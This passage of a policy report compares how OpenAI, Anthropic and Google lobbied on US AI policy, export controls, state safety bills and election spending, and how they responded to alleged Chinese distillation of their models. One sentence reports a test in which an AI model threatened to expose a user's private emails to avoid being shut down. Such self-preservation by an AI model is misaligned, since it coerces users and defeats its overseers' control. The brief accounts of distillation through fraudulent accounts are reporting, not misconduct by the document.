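| Copyright | Protect training on copyrighted work | No position | Protect training on copyrighted work |
| Energy | New transmission lines, faster permits | 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027, faster permits | New transmission lines, faster permits |
| International agreements | A compact with allies on infrastructure and security | Agreements against chip smuggling | Common testing standards with "aligned countries" |
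| Mentions of China | About 35 | 6 | 2 |
| Requests for coordination with China | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Requests for an advantage over China | 13 | 4 | 1 |

### Holding China back

Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, presented nearly everything his company wanted as a way to beat the Chinese Communist Party (Lehane, 2025). He wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model showed that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. He wanted to keep American technology out of China and sell as much of it as possible everywhere else.

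A rule from the last days of the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers that determined how easily they could buy advanced American chips. Lehane wanted to keep the tiers but move more countries into the top one and abolish the caps on how much computing power a country could buy. China and its allies would stay at the bottom, with no access to American AI systems. He also suggested global bans on Chinese AI infrastructure, including Huawei chips. These measures might have protected America's lead, and would also have removed competitors from markets that OpenAI hoped to enter.

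Anthropic (2025) concentrated on gaps in the export controls. American companies could still sell China the H20, a chip introduced in 2024. It was worse than the best chips at the first stage of training but very good at generating text, which matters for reinforcement learning, where a model improves by making many attempts at a task and getting feedback on them. Anthropic asked the government to control the H20 too. It also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the United States before they hosted data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. Buyers in middle-tier countries could order almost 1,700 H100s, a leading chip, without review, at a cost of about $40 million. Anthropic thought this limit was too high.

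Google was less enthusiastic about export controls. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) complained that the three-tier rule put disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers, of which Google is one of the largest. The company supported more resources for the agency that enforces the controls but also wanted quicker export licences.

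Anthropic's position matches Amodei's preference for restricting chips, but he had also wanted America to use part of the resulting lead for safety. In its submission, Anthropic said the controls were meant to create a durable lead, and did not suggest that anyone give up part of it.

### Speeding America up

Amodei favored restricting China more than accelerating America, but his company asked the government for both. It wanted a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and it expected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by then. One of its reasons was that American developers who could not get enough power at home might move their work to authoritarian countries that offered cheap power, and those countries could steal the model weights.

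OpenAI wanted a programme of transmission lines and gas pipelines as ambitious as the interstate highways, and special zones where AI projects might skip some environmental reviews. Google called a possible shortage of new energy the core constraint on AI infrastructure in the near term. Removing that constraint would help America against China, but it would also speed up every American lab at once, although several of their leaders say they would prefer the opposite.

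American developers rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. Lehane wrote that if they lost it while Chinese developers trained on whatever they liked, "the race for AI is effectively over", the most dramatic claim in any of the three submissions. He also wanted the government to stop other countries from imposing their laws on American AI companies and "slowing our rate of progress". Google asked for much the same copyright exemption without mentioning China, arguing that asking permission would mean long and unpredictable negotiations with rights holders. OpenAI's commercial interest in the policy was as plain as Google's, so its appeal to national security deserves some suspicion.

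### Testing and state laws

OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily share what they knew about their models and let federal agencies test them, in return for protection from liability, including from state rules about the security of frontier models. Lehane cited a count of 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year and acknowledged that only Congress could override state law.

Lehane argued that state AI laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. The same is true of any safety rule that binds only American companies, including a federal one. His argument therefore supports international rules at least as well as it supports fewer domestic ones, but he concluded only that there should be fewer domestic rules.

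Google also wanted a federal override of state laws, and voluntary evaluations led by the Department of Commerce. It wrote that AI policymaking had for too long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks", and argued that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on model development.

Anthropic went further on testing. It asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, the federal body that had been testing its models, and to build up the government's ability to evaluate any powerful system, foreign or domestic. It wrote that if the evidence showed critical risks to national security, developers like itself "should be required to test their systems for these risks". It offered some evidence, reporting that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model, had made worrying progress in helping with parts of biological weapons development, and that R1 would answer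 most questions about such weapons.

Anthropic hedged its request, but still raised the possibility of compulsory testing. The administration was unlikely to welcome that. In January it had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, complaining of "burdensome government requirements".

### Agreements with friends

All three companies wanted some form of international agreement. OpenAI proposed a "Compact for AI" in which American allies would pool capital and supply chains, accept common security standards and compete with China's infrastructure alliances. Anthropic wanted the anti-smuggling agreements, along with closer cooperation between labs and the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

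Google's proposal had the most to do with safety. The company wanted the United States and aligned countries to develop standards for advanced models and promote worldwide agreement on which risks were too great. Each developer would show that it had worked with its home government on rigorous tests, and other countries would accept the results. Google would benefit commercially, since it would not have to repeat the tests in every market. But a coordinated slowdown would also need common risk thresholds.

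Some of Anthropic's requests could serve the same purpose. It asked that American intelligence agencies make studying adversaries' AI programmes a top priority. Agencies that follow a rival's progress closely are better able to notice if the rival breaks an agreement, which would reduce the fear of secret defection that Anthropic described in 2026. In 2025, however, Anthropic justified the work as a way to provide strategic warning and support export controls.

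### What the count can show

The table's totals include requests for an advantage if the company named China, or its ruling party, when making or justifying the request, and wanted to deny China something or keep America ahead of it. Repeated requests count once. OpenAI's 13 requests range from wider chip controls to faster adoption of AI by government departments. Anthropic's four are for American dominance in general, control of the H20, the anti-smuggling agreements and better government testing. Google's single request was to keep a procedure for challenging bad patents, partly because foreign companies, including Chinese ones, could use such patents to obstruct American developers. Merging OpenAI's overlapping proposals on exports would bring its total nearer to ten but wouldn't change the order of the companies.

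Anthropic mentioned China about a sixth as often as OpenAI did but was more specific about closing gaps in the chip controls. The number of mentions is therefore a poor measure of how hard each company wanted to press China, though it reasonably reflects how much each used the country as an argument.

The zeros for coordination are harder to interpret. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025) announced that the plan would set out how to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". Companies tend to describe what they want in terms of the government's goals, so this emphasis may have discouraged them from proposing coordination. However, the notice also listed "international collaboration" among the topics for comment. It allowed 15 pages, of which Anthropic used ten and Google twelve, so either had room to suggest exploratory talks with China about verification.

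Including that paragraph might have lost a company some goodwill in Washington, and no company thought it worth the risk. A leader who thought cooperation with China was nearly hopeless, as Amodei did at the time, would have left it out, and so would one who did not want cooperation at all. The submissions don't show which reason applied, but the companies' proposals on other occasions give some indication.

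### OpenAI's agency for superintelligence

On 22 May 2023, Altman and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a short proposal, *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the leading developers would need "some degree of coordination", and gave two examples of how it might work. Major governments could set up a joint project and bring existing efforts into it, or everyone could agree to limit how much the capability of frontier AI grows each year.

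The second example describes a coordinated slowdown without calling it one, and it came more than three years before Amodei proposed pacing the frontier. The founders offered it as a possibility and did not say what the limit should be or promise that OpenAI would accept one.

The founders also thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. It would cover only projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could send inspectors, demand audits, test whether a developer met safety standards, and restrict how widely they released a system. The founders suggested tracking computing power and energy use to make enforcement practical. Companies could start by voluntarily following some of the future agency's rules, and individual countries could then make them compulsory. The founders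 opposed trying to stop superintelligence altogether, which they thought would require something like global surveillance and might still fail.

Altman had made a similar case to the Senate six days earlier. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he recommended that the government consider licensing or registration for models above a crucial capability threshold, and look at ways to extend licensing worldwide. He was blunter in person, proposing an American or global agency that could "take that license away" (The Christian Science Monitor, *ChatGPT CEO to Congress*, 2023).

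Senator Dick Durbin asked another witness, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, how an international body could get authority over companies outside America. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman added that "we do need something global", conceded that this sounded naive, and cited the IAEA as a precedent. He thought America could set standards that other countries would have to cooperate with, because so few companies make the necessary chips and America has so much power over them.

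In 2023, Altman described control of the chip supply as a way to bring other countries under common rules. In 2025, Lehane proposed using that control in the same way with friendly countries. Under his version of the three tiers, they would gain easier access to American technology by adopting democratic principles for AI and guarding against smuggling, but OpenAI proposed only exclusion for China.

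Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a hearing that the chairman, Ted Cruz, opened by saying that America had to beat China (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025). In his written testimony, Altman said that an American-led version of AI must prevail over an authoritarian one (*Testimony of Sam Altman*, 2025). He still said that AGI would have to be safe to reach its potential, but the written testimony contained no proposal for licensing or an international agency. Fortune (2025) reported that he warned against letting ill-considered regulation slow America down.

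Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to help develop standards. Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). The other three said yes. Altman's answer is thin evidence because he was responding to a yes-or-no question, but OpenAI had asked the government to coordinate technical standards for frontier models only two months before. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described the hearing as a notable shift in posture for some industry leaders, including Altman.

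Some of the change is less sharp than it looks. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that he wanted America to stay in the lead. The founders' proposal was about superintelligence, which they defined as far more capable than AGI, so OpenAI could say it was too early for an international agency. The first hearing was also about oversight, while the second was about competition.

Altman told the 2025 hearing that he was confident of reaching AGI during Trump's term. In 2023 he and his co-founders had called it only conceivable that AI would exceed expert level in most fields within ten years, yet they thought it was time to start planning how to govern what came next. By 2025 he was more confident that the technology was close, but he asked for less control. He had also stopped recommending an agency that could have inspected Chinese projects along with American ones. The change in Washington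 is a more likely reason for this than DeepSeek's progress, because few in the new administration would have supported the 2023 proposal. DeepSeek's progress might explain why he worried more about China, but not why he dropped a proposal that could have subjected Chinese projects to inspection.

### Anthropic after the Paris summit

After governments, companies and researchers met in Paris in February 2025 for the AI Action Summit, Anthropic called the result a "missed opportunity". It listed three subjects for the next summit, starting with the need for democracies to keep the lead, followed by the security risks of AI and the disruption of jobs. So Anthropic raised the lead over authoritarian countries even when it was not answering a question from the US government.

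After the Paris summit, the company discussed risk in considerably stronger terms than in its submission to the US government a few weeks later. It warned after the summit that AI models could deceive their users and pursue unintended goals, and cited a scientific report on "loss of control". Its March submission was mostly about weapons, theft and foreign adversaries. The closest the submission came to discussing loss of control was a request for a study of the security that "highly agentic models" might need.

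Anthropic also softened its position on disclosure. In February it said that governments needed to enforce the transparency of companies' safety plans. In March it told the administration to find ways to "encourage" companies to share more information. Here the audience does seem to have affected what Anthropic asked for, not just how it explained the request. Its position on China was consistent. It did not propose an agreement with China to limit development in either document, although it told the Paris participants that international talks should do more about security risks.

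### Later filings

The administration published its plan in July 2025. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed much of it, noted that many of the recommendations reflected the company's own, and called for strict export controls and transparency standards. Anthropic had asked for standards before, but in March it had asked the government only to encourage transparency.

Google and Anthropic also commented on a separate federal plan for AI research. Washington Technology's *Industry calls for more research funding, public-private partnerships* (2025) reported that companies wanted more research money, an American lead in setting standards and partnerships with government.

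In September, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025), which advises the president, asked the narrower question of which federal rules were unnecessarily hindering AI. OpenAI (2025) replied in October with a submission about energy and infrastructure, again framing its answer in the government's terms. It praised the administration for recognising that America's lead depended on chips, data, talent and energy.

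By the summer of 2026, leaders were publicly asking for more than their companies had requested in 2025. Google had asked for voluntary evaluations, but Hassabis proposed a standards organisation whose tests would eventually become compulsory for the American market. Altman proposed a certification forum that would revive part of his 2023 idea. Like Lehane's tiers, the forum would use access to American models as leverage, and China could take part only if America was willing to let it qualify.

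## Which binding laws the companies backed and which they fought

A leader who wants restraint but fears acting alone has good reason to want a law, because it would restrain competitors too. American legislators have proposed several such laws since 2024. Anthropic has supported more of them than its rivals have, although it helped to soften the strictest bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed that bill, but OpenAI has since come to support mandatory federal testing.

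| Measure | What it would do | Company positions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Require safety plans, audits and a way to shut models down, with liability for harm | Anthropic leaned in favour after amendments; OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Make developers publish safety plans, follow them and report incidents | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI wanted federal or European agreements to count instead | Law |
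| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Require safety plans and faster incident reports | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI later wanted a federal law based on the state ones | Law |
| Ten-year freeze on state AI laws, Congress (2025) | Stop states from regulating AI | Anthropic opposed; OpenAI and Google had asked for narrower overrides | Removed by the Senate |
| Great American AI Act, Congress (2026) | Require audits and disclosure, and override some state laws for three years | Anthropic would accept an override only with a rigorous federal law; OpenAI's own plan included an override | Draft |

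### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to test whether such a model could help someone cause mass casualties or attack public infrastructure, and write a plan to prevent it. The bill would also have required a "kill switch" and, according to Michigan Public (2024), made developers legally liable for harm their models caused.

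The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quoted Google's warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Meta wrote that the bill would deter innovation and discourage developers from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, because they would fear being held responsible for what others did with them. This was a bigger problem for Meta than for its rivals, because a company that keeps its model weights private can cut off a customer who misuses the model.

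OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener its objections to SB 1047 on 21 August. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, supported the bill's aim but wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models. He wrote that a federal framework would help America "maintain its competitive advantage against countries like China", and that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California.

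Both arguments are weaker than they sound. The bill applied to any company doing business in California, so a developer could not have escaped it by moving its headquarters, and a Chinese developer would have had to comply if it wanted Californian customers. Kwon's case for federal expertise on weapons was better, but no comparable federal law was close to passing. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was mostly right, since Kwon objected to which government would enforce the safety plans, not to what they had to contain.

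On the same day, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. Anthropic (2024) had earlier offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and many of its proposed amendments had since been adopted. Amodei now thought the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but he was not certain. He agreed with Kwon that in theory the federal government might handle these risks best, but he drew the opposite conclusion because he doubted Congress would act in time.

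Anthropic's amendments targeted the original bill's plans to create a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance, and to let the state enforce the rules before anyone was harmed. Anthropic thought this approach too rigid for such a young field. Wiener dropped the office and narrowed the early enforcement, but the attorney general could still ask a court to intervene before harm occurred, a power Amodei called "a vector for overreach". A legally enforced slowdown would also need the power to intervene before harm occurs.

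Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could create "a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, while the bill applied stringent standards to even the basic functions of large ones.

### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

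Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, to carry out its recommendations. It became law exactly a year after the veto, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The full requirements apply to developers that cross the same computing threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must:

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and follow it
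- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger
- send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called this a "very light-touch approach". To satisfy opponents, legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The lower maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full rules.

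SB 53 gives some legal force to promises like those in Anthropic's scaling policy, because a company that ignores its published plan now breaks the law. But the company writes the plan and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. So the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

Anthropic was the first major lab to endorse the bill. Anthropic (2025) argued that without it, competition might push labs to cut back their safety work and disclose less. One would expect this reasoning from a company in an assurance game, though the bill required little of Anthropic. Amodei told KQED (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, 2025) that the disclosures were "something that Anthropic actually already does".

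In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice, as OpenAI had. The company again cited China, writing that Chinese developers were unlikely to obey state laws and would "benefit from patchwork regulations that bog down their US competitors". The committee's summary of positions on SB 53 does not mention OpenAI, Google or Meta, but it lists several technology trade associations as opposing the bill or demanding changes. A company's silence is weak evidence that it was neutral, because a trade association can fight a bill on behalf of members who don't want to do so publicly.

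In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December followed California's disclosure rules more closely, though it gave companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Amodei has since said that Anthropic helped pass the act and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315. OpenAI came to treat the state laws as a model for Congress. Google's and Meta's positions on the New York act are less well documented.

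### Overriding the states

Republicans in Congress tried in 2025 to freeze state regulation of AI for ten years. Amodei argued against the freeze in the *New York Times* that June, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. He described a test in which Anthropic's newest model had threatened to expose a user's private emails to avoid being shut down. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. In March, OpenAI and Google had asked the White House for federal overrides of state AI laws, though these would have been narrower than the freeze.

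A more serious proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, appeared in June 2026. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models, which could include the laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI after its release. In return, frontier labs would have to disclose the risks they had assessed before releasing a model, and give auditors full access to their records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reported penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

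The federal requirements would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but worse than nothing as written because it overrode so many state laws. Anthropic took a similar position, telling Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (The American Bazaar, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, 2026).

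### A power to block releases

Anthropic put forward its own version of such a law that month. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that disclosure had been the right goal while the dangers were unclear, but that the evidence had changed. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that AI could find serious weaknesses in the software on which banks and governments depend. He now wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether aircraft are safe to fly. It would work in three steps:

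1. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.
2. The government would judge from the results whether the risk was acceptable.
3. If it was not, the government could block the release or reverse it, with safeguards against political favouritism.

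Anthropic's detailed framework (2026) sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. To be covered, a developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Penalties would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

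Two years earlier, Amodei had worried about a court order that came before any harm. He argues in his defence that rules written too early would have imposed pointless work and missed the worst risks. He can fairly claim to have foreseen the change, because he wrote in his 2024 letter that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. But he also wrote there that dangerous misuse might be only one to three years away, and he complains in the new essay that Congress can take several years to act. On those timescales, work on a law meant to be ready for 2026 had to start around 2024, when Anthropic was asking Wiener for weaker enforcement.

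OpenAI had published its plan eight days before Anthropic. The plan would require companies to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, evaluate the most capable models before release. longform.social reported that it would not give regulators the authority to approve or block a release. The plan would also override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", a phrase thezvi quoted in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* observed that OpenAI had specified the override far more fully than the methods of measurement, the thresholds or the assessors.

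OpenAI's plan would give a company worried about a reckless rival much less protection than Amodei's, because the rival could fail its evaluation and still release the model, facing only some bad publicity. Altman had wanted stronger rules in 2023, when he told the Senate that an agency should be able to take away a developer's licence. But the plan went much further than the voluntary testing OpenAI had asked for in March 2025.

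Hassabis's July proposal is closer to Amodei's, because it would eventually keep models that fail its tests out of the American market. Meta has offered nothing comparable and is unlikely to, because Zuckerberg considers even a month's delay a safety hazard.

Amodei's proposed power to block a model applies to its release, so it would not necessarily stop a company from training the model or using it internally to build the next one, which is how Anthropic expects recursive self-improvement to happen. A legal limit on self-improvement itself came up only later in the year. Like Hassabis's tests, the blocking power would also not cover Chinese labs without American customers. For China, Amodei proposed tighter export controls and a coalition of democracies that other countries could join by meeting its standards.

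### Money for the midterms

Supporters and opponents of regulation also spent heavily on the November 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI political network, Leading the Future, opened in August 2025 and generally opposes strict rules. Rozen (2026) reported that it had raised $125 million. Its donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna, along with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in OpenAI. These donors have a stake in OpenAI, but their gifts did not come from the company.

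Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to three super PACs, campaigns on the other side, for AI safeguards. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and announced another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026), but barred it from using either gift to influence an election. Many news outlets had assumed the first gift would pay for election advertising until Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed the restriction. Transformer concluded that Public First might be "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger".

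The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a nonprofit of this kind usually has to keep its political activity below half of its spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can then spend nearly as much of other donors' money on elections.

Amodei's personal money had no such restriction, and he gave $1 million of it to the Public First super PAC (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026). He and five employees together gave more than $2.2 million, according to a Bloomberg report cited in InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026).

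The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in New York. They spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million to support or oppose him (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Bloomberg's count for the New York race was higher, at more than $29 million. Bores lost in June and said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

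Leading the Future then became more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and its network had reported $34 million in cash. The AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina, and so did most of the Republicans they backed (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency groups spent on competitive races went to losing candidates. It is hard to tell how much frontier safety contributed to these losses, since voters were also angry about data centres and jobs.

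The Bores race is the clearest case of political spending prompted by a particular bill. Other legislators could see that writing an AI safety law might draw millions of dollars in spending against them, but also millions in support.

### Sincerity or protection from rivals?

Anthropic presents its support for regulation as evidence that its calls for restraint are sincere. Critics see regulatory capture, in which an established company uses rules to protect itself from competitors. A large lab can afford lawyers and testers that a start-up cannot. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) warned that the bill would further concentrate AI in a few large companies and harm open-source developers. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

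The simplest version of the charge, that companies back regulation to burden start-ups, does not fit the bills well, because a company with that aim would want the rules to cover start-ups. SB 1047 covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train, and SB 53 reserves most of its duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. Legislators raised the SB 53 threshold from $100 million, and Anthropic endorsed the bill with the higher figure. Anthropic's own 2026 framework also exempted companies whose revenue and spending fall below set thresholds. But Newsom's objection also applies to these exemptions, since a small developer could build a dangerous model cheaply and face few of the rules.

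Capture can be subtler, though. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) found that modest state bills mirroring industry practice had become law, while the strictest had failed. Large labs may prefer mild rules they already follow, because those rules can take the place of harsher ones and impose new costs mainly on less-prepared big competitors. Even without being covered, open-source developers could suffer if Meta or another large company stopped releasing models for them to build on.

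Anthropic's support for SB 53 is little evidence of whether the company was sincere or self-interested, because either motive would have led it to back a law that burdened it so little. Its lukewarm support for SB 1047 is better evidence of sincerity, since that bill carried real liability and Anthropic's main rivals opposed it, but the support came after Anthropic had won many of the changes it wanted. The power to block releases would be a much greater burden for a company at the front of the field, because its models would often be the first to reach a dangerous level. But a lab could benefit from the tests if it expected to pass them more easily than its rivals.

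The best evidence of Anthropic's motives would come from a rule that hurt it more than its competitors. If the company still backed Amodei's proposal when a regulator was about to block its best model and allow a rival's, protection from competition would be a poor explanation for its support. Its private lobbying would also be useful evidence, particularly whether it asks legislators for stricter tests or for tests that resemble its existing ones. After a law passes, researchers could check whether new companies keep reaching the frontier.

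The same approach works for companies that oppose rules. OpenAI said in 2024 that it opposed state regulation because the federal government should regulate AI instead. It now accepts mandatory federal evaluation, which supports that explanation. If it opposed a federal power to block unsafe models, concern about differing state laws could not explain its opposition.

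## How leaders responded to the copying of their models in China

American safety laws can do little about a Chinese developer that trains its models on the outputs of American models but sells nothing in America. From January 2025, the leading labs increasingly believed that their advances were reaching China this way. The second-best argument depends on a lasting lead, so a leader who thinks his company's work is leaking has to respond, whether by building faster, sharing less, pressing for tighter export controls, or reconsidering an agreement with the rival.

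### Two explanations for R1

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, in January 2025. Its app soon became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store. Altman called the model "impressive", especially for its price, and said it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor", as The Hill reported in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. He promised to bring some releases forward. He added that OpenAI was mostly excited to continue with its research plan, according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*.

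So Altman's first response was to promise more speed. Within two days, OpenAI had told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of distillation, in breach of its terms of service (Semafor, *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model*, 2025). Altman may already have suspected copying when he wrote his post. In 2024, security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had noticed people with alleged links to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's developer interface, according to Just Security. But Altman presented his promise of earlier releases as an answer to competition, so it is poor evidence that copying made him want to go faster.

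In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei explained R1 by falling costs, without appealing to copying. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling by about a factor of four each year, so a model as good as the American ones of a year earlier should have cost three or four times less. DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, was also somewhat worse than those models, which he counted as another factor of two. He concluded that a cost eight times lower would have been on trend.

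He credited DeepSeek with real engineering innovations in V3 but was less interested in R1, which added a stage of reinforcement learning. He argued that every company was still spending very little on this stage and that raising that spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so several companies could build good reasoning models at about the same time. He took no position on whether DeepSeek had also distilled American models, and later told ChinaTalk that he had not looked closely at OpenAI's evidence. If his explanation is right, stricter checks on OpenAI's customers would have made little difference to R1.

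Amodei called for tighter controls on chip exports to China. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, he thought, it might put more of its talent and money into military uses and take a commanding lead. If it could not, America and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one through recursive self-improvement. He wrote that R1 made export controls "even more existentially important", but neither R1 nor distillation gave him the idea, since he had already argued for tighter controls a few weeks before R1 came out.

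Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) drew the opposite lesson from R1, arguing that the controls might be speeding China up by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Amodei thought DeepSeek had too many chips for a shortage to be the main explanation for R1. That is reasonable, but it also means the controls had not yet held DeepSeek back much. He expected them to matter more with the next generation of data centres.

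He welcomed one kind of copying, telling ChinaTalk he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's methods for making AI systems more reliable.

### Anthropic turns away Chinese-owned customers

In the same interview, Amodei suggested that China could share the benefits of AI by renting time on American models. A Chinese company might use one to develop a cancer drug or produce energy more efficiently, while the provider blocked questions about hydrogen bombs. He called this useful trade that should happen.

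Seven months later, however, his company tightened its restrictions. Anthropic's terms already ruled out customers in China, but Chinese companies were still getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic wrote that authoritarian governments could compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It now refused any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries its terms excluded. The Decoder reported that Anthropic also worried that these customers could use distillation to speed up their own AI development.

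Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described this as the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the move would affect revenue. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) linked it to Amodei's campaign for sanctions on Chinese technology, which he had stepped up after R1. Anthropic itself gave leakage as a reason for sharing less, but only alongside espionage and military use.

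Distillation makes it hard to carry out Amodei's idea of renting models to China. A provider can refuse a question about a bomb, but someone collecting training data mostly asks for ordinary things, such as working code or a well-argued analysis. Providers can detect this by the pattern of requests across thousands of accounts.

### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI believed that DeepSeek employees had used outside services to hide where their requests to its models came from, and had written code to collect the answers automatically. It also complained of networks of unauthorised resellers. Besides its commercial objection, OpenAI argued that copied models often lose the originals'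 safeguards, including those against misuse in biology and chemistry. Mahmood, who testified to the same committee in April, gave the memo's title as *Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI*.

The same day, Google reported that "commercially motivated" groups were trying to clone Gemini, but did not name them (The Deep View, *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*).

Eleven days later, Anthropic published the most detailed figures in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, the company wrote to two senators accusing people linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign, which had used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a report carried by Euronext. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against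 Claude* reported that this campaign had concentrated on software engineering and the ability to carry out long tasks as an agent with little supervision.

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers, avoiding politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Agents, coding, using a computer, vision |
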